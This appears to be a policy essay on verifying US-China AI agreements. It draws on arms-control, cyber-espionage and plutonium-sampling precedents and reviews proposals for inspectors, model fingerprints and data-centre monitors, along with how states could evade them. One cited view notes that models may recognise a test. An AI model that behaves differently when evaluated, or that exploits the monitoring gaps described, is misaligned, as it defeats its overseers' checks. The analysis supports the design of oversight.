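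In September 2015 Presidents Xi Jinping and Barack Obama promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. The promise did not cover spying for national security. The year before, the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking into companies, and it was threatening sanctions when the promise was made.

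Hacking from China did fall. The American security firm FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China, and reported that they broke into more than 60 networks a month in early 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye also attributed it to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and to pressure from Washington.

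In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The following month American prosecutors charged two men, alleging that they had stolen business secrets from dozens of companies while working with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

China may have kept the promise for a year or two and abandoned it as relations with the Trump administration worsened. Or hacking may have moved from the army to the more skilful Ministry of State Security, so that foreigners noticed less of it. The promise's wording makes the dispute harder to settle, because a stolen engine design could help both an air force and an airliner manufacturer, and investigators can seldom prove which the thief meant to help.

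Unlike the CFC-11 case, the theft was state policy, at least where government hackers carried it out. Beijing could order those hackers to stop and later to resume.

### How democracies leave and break agreements

Democracies often withdraw from agreements openly. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Fairley and colleagues list its later withdrawals from the Paris climate agreement, the World Health Organization and the Iran nuclear deal, and name Britain, Brazil and Argentina among the other democracies that have left major international organisations or considered leaving.

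Iran was at first a more reliable partner in the nuclear deal than the United States. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits on enriched uranium before President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. Iran began to exceed those limits about a year later. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably ask whether an American promise on AI would survive the next presidential election.

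When a state openly withdraws from a treaty, the other side at least knows where it stands. The United States and its NATO allies say Russia secretly tested a missile that a 1987 treaty banned. Russia insisted that the missile's range was within the limits, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The two countries' records on chemical weapons differ in a similar way. The United States finished destroying its stockpile 11 years after its 2012 deadline, but reported the delays. Inspectors confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared. The following March, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a Soviet-designed nerve agent. Britain held the Russian state responsible, but Russia denies involvement.

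Democracies can also fail to control their experts. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that scientists at a state institute had enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000 without telling international inspectors. The government said it had learned of the work only while preparing the fuller declarations that a new inspection agreement required.

### Promises about AI

The AI promises made so far are vaguer than any of these treaties, and none is legally binding.

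| Promise | How specific it is | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI, with 15 other companies, May 2024: set danger thresholds and halt any model that can't be kept below them | Has a deadline, but each company chooses its own thresholds | No policy apparent by the deadline |
| 17 Chinese companies, December 2024: set up safety teams, test models and be more open | No thresholds | The companies' own accounts, and few published test results |
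| China and the United States, November 2024: humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | One sentence, with no definition of control | None in public from either side |
| China and the United States, November 2026: humans take part in military decisions that use AI | No published text, and the scope is unclear | None in public from either side |

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, made its promise at an international AI summit in Seoul. DailyAI's *Tech companies across the globe commit to fresh set of voluntary rules* (2024) also lists the Technology Innovation Institute, from the United Arab Emirates, among the signatories. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) says their absence did not necessarily show a lack of interest. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitment to halt extremely risky models but said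 it would need to be backed by formal regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The signatories were supposed to publish their policies by the Paris summit in February 2025. The Emirati company G42 did, but Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the French company Mistral do not appear to have done so. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work, which is in the spirit of the promise. But nobody can show that a company has exceeded the level of danger it considers intolerable if the company never states what that level is.

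American companies have also complied unevenly. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety documentation until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

The December 2024 commitments brought in many more Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. AI Frontiers says they closely mirror the Seoul commitments. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) summarises them as covering safety teams, rigorous testing, protection of data and infrastructure, greater transparency and safety research. But the December commitments leave out the promise to stop, which was the most demanding part of the Seoul text.

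In July 2025, DeepSeek and other companies described how they had carried out the commitments. These accounts are some evidence, but the companies assessed themselves. SemiAnalysis found that very few Chinese model releases came with published safety results. This is a poor record on transparency, but it does not clearly break the commitments, which never required companies to publish results for every model.

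The nuclear statement of November 2024 probably required neither government to give up much, because neither is known to have wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Xi's agreement was still a small step forward, because two months earlier China had declined to endorse an international document on military AI that included a similar principle. The word "control" is open to interpretation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could let a few officers in a bunker launch a retaliatory strike if the country's leaders were dead. The officers would have launched the strike themselves, but they would have relied on machines for information about the attack.

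The 2026 understanding on military decisions is even less clear. AsiaOne reports that Bessent gave two versions of it in one interview. The first was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while the second applied only to a "major military operation". An AI system that picks targets for a single drone might break the first version but not the second.

The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither China nor the United States has explained how the understanding on human control will work. Each country would also find it very hard to check the other's weapons, because the same drone can fly with or without a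 human approving its targets.

### Can Beijing make its companies comply?

China's leaders can stop a company quickly. In November 2020, regulators suspended the stock market listing of the financial technology company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. An American president who tried to block a listing this way would quickly face a lawsuit.

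Beijing has more trouble enforcing rules against many small offenders. In 2021 it banned bitcoin mining, which uses warehouses full of computers. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell to zero that July but was back above 20% by September. Miners had probably kept working in secret and hidden their locations for a while.

Suppose each company has a 99% chance of obeying an order, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is 95% for five AI laboratories but less than 0.01% for a thousand foam factories. A promise to test frontier models before release should therefore be much easier for Beijing to enforce than the ban on CFC-11. A promise to stop people from misusing open-weight models would be harder to enforce, because thousands of companies and individuals already have copies.

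Local loyalties could still undermine inspections. A city that owns shares in its leading AI company has a reason to warn the company about them. Germany, a democracy, had a similar problem with Volkswagen. The state of Lower Saxony holds 20% of the votes in the company, and German regulators failed for years to notice that its cars used software to recognise official pollution tests and reduce emissions only during them. Volkswagen sold about 11 million such cars before American regulators, following up measurements by researchers at West Virginia University, exposed the fraud in 2015.

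Once Volkswagen's fraud was public, however, customers sued, prosecutors in two countries charged managers, and the company paid more than $30 billion. German officials could not have protected it from this. The fate of a Chinese company in the same position would depend much more on whether the party still found it useful.

Democratic governments can also lose the power to enforce a promise. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. China's leaders are less likely to lose an enforcement power this way, but they can decide not to use it. If they secretly broke an AI agreement, no Chinese court would stop them, and engineers who knew about it could not safely tell anyone in the country.

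## What can be checked without trusting the reporting state?

If nobody inside a country can safely expose a broken promise about AI, other countries need evidence that doesn't depend on that state's word. Verification is any process that supplies it. It has worked where outsiders could measure something physical, such as the dust in Chinese cities or the banned CFC-11 drifting toward South Korea. Safety tests and model training leave no such trace in the air, so most proposals try either to make developers keep records they can't later change or to monitor the computers they use.

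### One promise, three kinds of check

On 24 November 2026, twelve researchers from American, British and Chinese institutions published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how China and the United States could check each other's AI promises. They want governments to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. They distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and concede that some of the methods are much less mature than others.

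The promise "we test every model before release" is too vague to check usefully, because a developer could keep it by running one easy test on an early version. A checkable version might say that the developer ran a named set of tests by a certain date, reported every result, and released the same model it tested.

Oversight relies on human inspectors, who could sit beside the engineers during tests, read the records and interview staff separately afterward. A good inspector may also notice something that no rule anticipated, such as a result that everyone seems anxious to skip. But inspectors may learn secrets, and they need a way to confirm that they are looking at the right model.

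Mathematics can prove that a released model is the one that was tested. Software can reduce a model's parameters to a short string of characters, or fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters even one parameter and reveals nothing about the parameters themselves. The developer could give this fingerprint to a foreign government on the day of the test. If the released model has the same fingerprint, it is the same model. Anyone can make this comparison for an open-weight model, so these checks could begin at once. For a closed model, outsiders also need hardware they trust to report the fingerprint of the model that is running.

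Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers often adjust a model between outside testing and release, and that even a harmless adjustment changes the model's fingerprint. They suggest keeping a secure record of every change, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one.

Infrastructure-based checks rely on equipment in the data centre. Devices attached to the network could log what the chips were doing, and power meters could show whether the log accounts for all the electricity used. These checks could reveal that thousands of the company's staff had used the model for a month before anyone tested it, which a fingerprint or a visiting inspector might miss.

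Even if all three kinds of check succeed, the test could still be useless. Scher and Thiergart think the science of safety testing is too young to give strong guarantees.

### What could start now and what needs new equipment

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, each of which should be able to catch violations by itself. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Two use devices outside the AI chips, one to sample the data passing between chips and the other to measure things like power use. The last uses security features inside the chips. The layers that depend on people could start soonest, because they need no new technology.

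The six layers would have to show four things: that a country describes its declared computing accurately, that this computing obeys the rules, that known data centres do nothing undeclared, and that there are no hidden ones. Suppose the chance of catching a violation is 90% for three of these and 30% for the other. A government that wants to cheat and knows the odds will cheat where the chance is 30%, so the whole system is only about 30% effective, and money spent raising the other three to 99% would be wasted.

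Adding layers of verification helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent layers that each catch half of all violations would together catch 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). But whistleblower programmes and interviews could both fail for the same reason in a country where people are afraid of the police.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) ask which of the agreements that governments might want could be verified. They make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres. Their main proposal combines monitoring devices with a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard together. One country would bring its secret model and the other its secret test questions, and only the verdict would leave the data centre.

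| Proposal | Usable now or within a year | Needs development or new equipment | Time its authors expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence | Network and power monitoring, more secure chips | No dates |
| Harack and colleagues | Checks on shared projects, satellite images | Monitoring devices outside the chips | Perhaps several months |
| | | Checks on what data centres compute | A few years of serious effort |
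| | | New features inside chips | Several years |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chip registers, inspectors who count chips | Proof that the tested model is the one in use | 1–4 years |
| | | Re-running parts of a training run to confirm it | 1–5 years |
| | | Secure processors fitted beside AI chips | 2–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart also list safety tests that developers report themselves. These are available immediately but give "very little confidence" on their own. The UN advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise holds that such reports can't replace outside checks.

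According to all three studies, monitoring devices outside the chips would probably be easier to introduce than new features inside them. AI chips are extremely complicated and their designers guard the details closely, so a foreign government can't easily confirm that a new feature does only what it should. Existing chips may also be too insecure to trust, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A separate monitoring device can be slower and simpler than an AI chip, and both sides can take a few apart to inspect them.

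In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in a chip it sold there, after members of the US Congress proposed making exported chips report their location. Nvidia said its chips had none. Chinese officials who worried about that proposal would be unlikely to welcome an American chip that reports on everything it computes.

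The estimates of months and years assume that somebody is working hard on the problem. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies were still asking the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. A 2025 forecast of "a few years" therefore does not guarantee results by 2028.

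The promises that Washington and Beijing have made are among the harder ones to check. Harack and colleagues think that verification of rules on AI weapons is very limited today and would still be limited after five years of effort, which would make the November understanding about humans in military decisions hard to check. They also think that a system for detecting AI emergencies could not be verified today, and that it "maybe" could be after five years.

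### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are hard to hide. Running 100,000 leading AI chips, including their servers and cooling, takes around 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes use. That requires power lines, substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

Smaller sites are harder to spot. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 chips in about two months, which would have taken about 3 megawatts, no more than a large hospital uses. Baker and colleagues designed their system for thousands of chips running for several months, so V3 was barely large enough to be covered. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites could reliably tell an AI data centre from other kinds, and would rather track the chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could register new ones as they leave the factory. The millions already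 sold would be harder to find. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty based on tracking chips, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs.

| Subject of a promise | What outsiders can observe on their own | What they would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Buildings, cooling, power lines | What the computers are doing |
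| AI chips | Factories, sales, customs records | Where many existing chips are |
| Power use | Grid connections, heat | Whether the power trains a model or serves customers |
| Safety tests | Published models, by testing them again | Results for unreleased models |
| Small-scale research | Very little | Almost everything |
| A company's internal use of its models | Very little | Which models it uses, and for what |
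| Accidents | Damage to other people's systems | Near misses |

It is therefore much easier for outsiders to see how much AI a country could build than how carefully it builds it. They could check a limit on the size of data centres fairly easily from abroad, but it would be close to impossible for them to check a promise to report near misses, even though that promise might do more for safety.

These studies acknowledge that every method they describe can be evaded with enough money and effort. A check can still be worthwhile if it makes cheating slower and more expensive, and if it means more people know about the cheating.

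### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The best precedent for building verification tools before a treaty is the agreement that the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov signed in Moscow in May 1986 with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group. Six weeks later, American seismologists had an instrument running at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet nuclear test site, and they soon added two more stations.

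The Reagan administration had long argued that a ban on nuclear tests could not be verified. The new stations showed that the Soviet Union would let foreigners with scientific equipment work near one of its most secret places, though this didn't settle the argument. The stations also collected data that nobody could get from abroad. In September 1987, Soviet scientists set off chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons, tiny by nuclear standards, and the stations recorded them from more than 150 kilometres away.

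Better data could also clear an innocent party. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and Washington had accused Moscow of probably breaking it. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion, Y, from the magnitude of the shock, m, with a formula of roughly this form:

m = a + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y.

The value of a is about 0.4 higher at the Kazakh site than in Nevada, because the older, harder rock there carries shock waves better. Anyone who applied Nevada's value to a test there would overestimate its size by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.75), or about 3.4, so a legal explosion of 100 kilotons would look like an illegal one of 340. American analysts made some allowance for this but disagreed about how large it should be. The stations' records supported a large correction. In 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit.

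Both governments restricted the project. When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in February 1987, it had the stations switched off during its explosions. The Reagan administration would not let Soviet scientists visit the planned sites around Nevada unless they also agreed to watch a demonstration of its preferred measuring method, so the stations there opened later. But in 1988 each government let the other's experts measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, and in 1990 the 1974 treaty came into force.

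AI researchers could follow the same order, with scientists from both countries testing a fingerprint or a network monitor on an unimportant model long before either government agreed to use it on an important one. But they couldn't detect a training run from ground vibrations, the way seismometers in Norway can detect an explosion in Kazakhstan.

### North Korea's plutonium

In 1992 North Korea opened all its declared nuclear facilities to international inspectors, who had previously monitored little more than a small research reactor. It reported that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams, far too little for a bomb.

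Inspectors from the IAEA wiped surfaces in the plant with cloth and sent the samples to laboratories abroad. Plutonium from a reactor contains a form called plutonium-241, which slowly turns into another element, americium. Chemical separation removes the americium and so resets the clock. Since half of the plutonium-241 decays in about 14.3 years, the ratio of americium to plutonium-241 after t years is

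2^(t/14.3) − 1.

That comes to 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the samples should have been the same age. The samples indicated at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium North Korea showed the inspectors also didn't match the waste supposedly left over from separating it.

American satellite photographs then suggested that North Korea had concealed two places where it might have stored more waste. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded to inspect them. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

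The samples proved that the declaration was false but not who had lied. Managers at the plant could have hidden two of the operations from their own leaders. The refusal made that much less likely, because a deceived government would have had strong reason to want the waste examined. Those verifying an AI agreement could use the same two steps, first looking for a contradiction and then asking for something that only a government with a secret would refuse.

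It also mattered that North Korea had to give an exact account. If it had declared only that its programme was peaceful, the three dates from the cloth samples would not have contradicted its declaration. AI developers could similarly declare when they trained a model, how many chips they used and what data they trained it on. Inspectors could then re-run random parts of the training to see whether they got the same results.

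Finding the lie did not stop the programme, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Nobody outside the country learned exactly how much plutonium it had made.

### What an inspection gives away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare mainly because of a tradeoff in monitoring. An inspection must reveal enough to show that a country is keeping its promise, but anything it reveals may also help an enemy. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, they will not reach an agreement, even if both would prefer to avoid an arms race.

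Iraq is one of their examples. In the 1990s, United Nations inspectors searched the country for forbidden weapons. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspectors' operation to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Saddam habitually lied about weapons, but he was right to suspect that some of the inspectors' equipment had another purpose.

AI makes the trade-off worse in one way, because inspectors could take the technology with them, which isn't a risk when they count missiles. Anyone who copies a model's parameters has the model. The training methods may be just as valuable, and an inspector could memorize the important ones.

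Mathematical techniques that Lawfare describes as privacy-preserving may improve these checks. They let one country run an agreed program on its own secret data and prove to another that the result is genuine, while revealing only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic, using a security feature of existing chips. But Anthropic wants the institute's tests to work, so the trial doesn't show whether the method would withstand a hostile government. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips would, since individual researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken similar protections.

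Some questions require much less access to answer than others. Whether a model scored below 20% on an agreed hacking test can be answered with a yes or no, but someone has to inspect a laboratory to judge whether it is careful.

### Who would refuse to be checked

Closed states have more to hide from inspectors, including things unrelated to the agreement. A foreigner who visits a Chinese data centre to ask about loss of control might come across the system that censors the internet. But secrecy doesn't always prevent inspection. The IAEA already inspects civilian nuclear facilities in China alongside two Chinese agencies that belong to party-led ministries. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on an online forum, suggests this arrangement as a model for AI. Those inspections, though, cover only facilities that China has chosen to open and exclude its weapons.

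The United States also resists inspection. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 on the condition that no sample taken on its territory would go to a foreign laboratory, and a 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If North Korea had imposed the same condition on samples, inspectors could not have sent the ones they took there abroad for analysis.

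Repression does the most damage to methods that depend on insiders. Suppose 200 people know about a violation and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If fear lowers each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report falls to 18%. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, so that nobody attracts attention by asking for one. They also warn that AI may reduce the number of people involved in the work. If only 20 people knew about the violation, the chance of at least one report would be 18% even if each person still had a 1% chance of reporting it.

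A democracy that protects corporate whistleblowers may not protect people who expose state secrets. In 1986 the technician Mordechai Vanunu told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons. Israeli agents abducted him from Italy, and he spent 18 years in prison.

Some Chinese experts publicly support verification. Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cooperation should come before trust, as it did in Cold War arms control. Dong wants outside parties to run tests that others can repeat, and developers to keep tamper-evident records of what their models do after release. Dong thinks checks must be continuous, independent and "jointly designed" because models change quickly and may recognise a test.

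Washington may find "jointly" the hardest word to accept. Dong complains that American institutions write the standards for American products, and that terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools for shutting out competitors. The complaint is partly fair, since the American government both tests Chinese models and restricts China's access to chips. But Dong criticises no Chinese developer and doesn't say whether foreigners could inspect one. The article quotes Xi with approval, so it probably expresses an opinion that Beijing permits rather than a policy. Xiao, also at Tsinghua, hopes more modestly that the official talks will build technical confidence.

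Many Americans suspect that cooperation on AI safety is a Chinese trick. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) express that concern in their title, *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation* (Siegel 2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks treated the absence of similar campaigners in China as a sign that the American movement to slow AI was manufactured. Trump said that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

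Verification is designed for dealing with a country one doesn't trust, so it ought to appeal to people who distrust China. But both countries would have to accept monitoring. An American official who wants a monitor in a Shanghai data centre would have to accept a Chinese-approved one in a Texas data centre, and persuade the company that owns the building to allow it. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to start preparing verification measures. This would at least reveal how much each side is willing to show.
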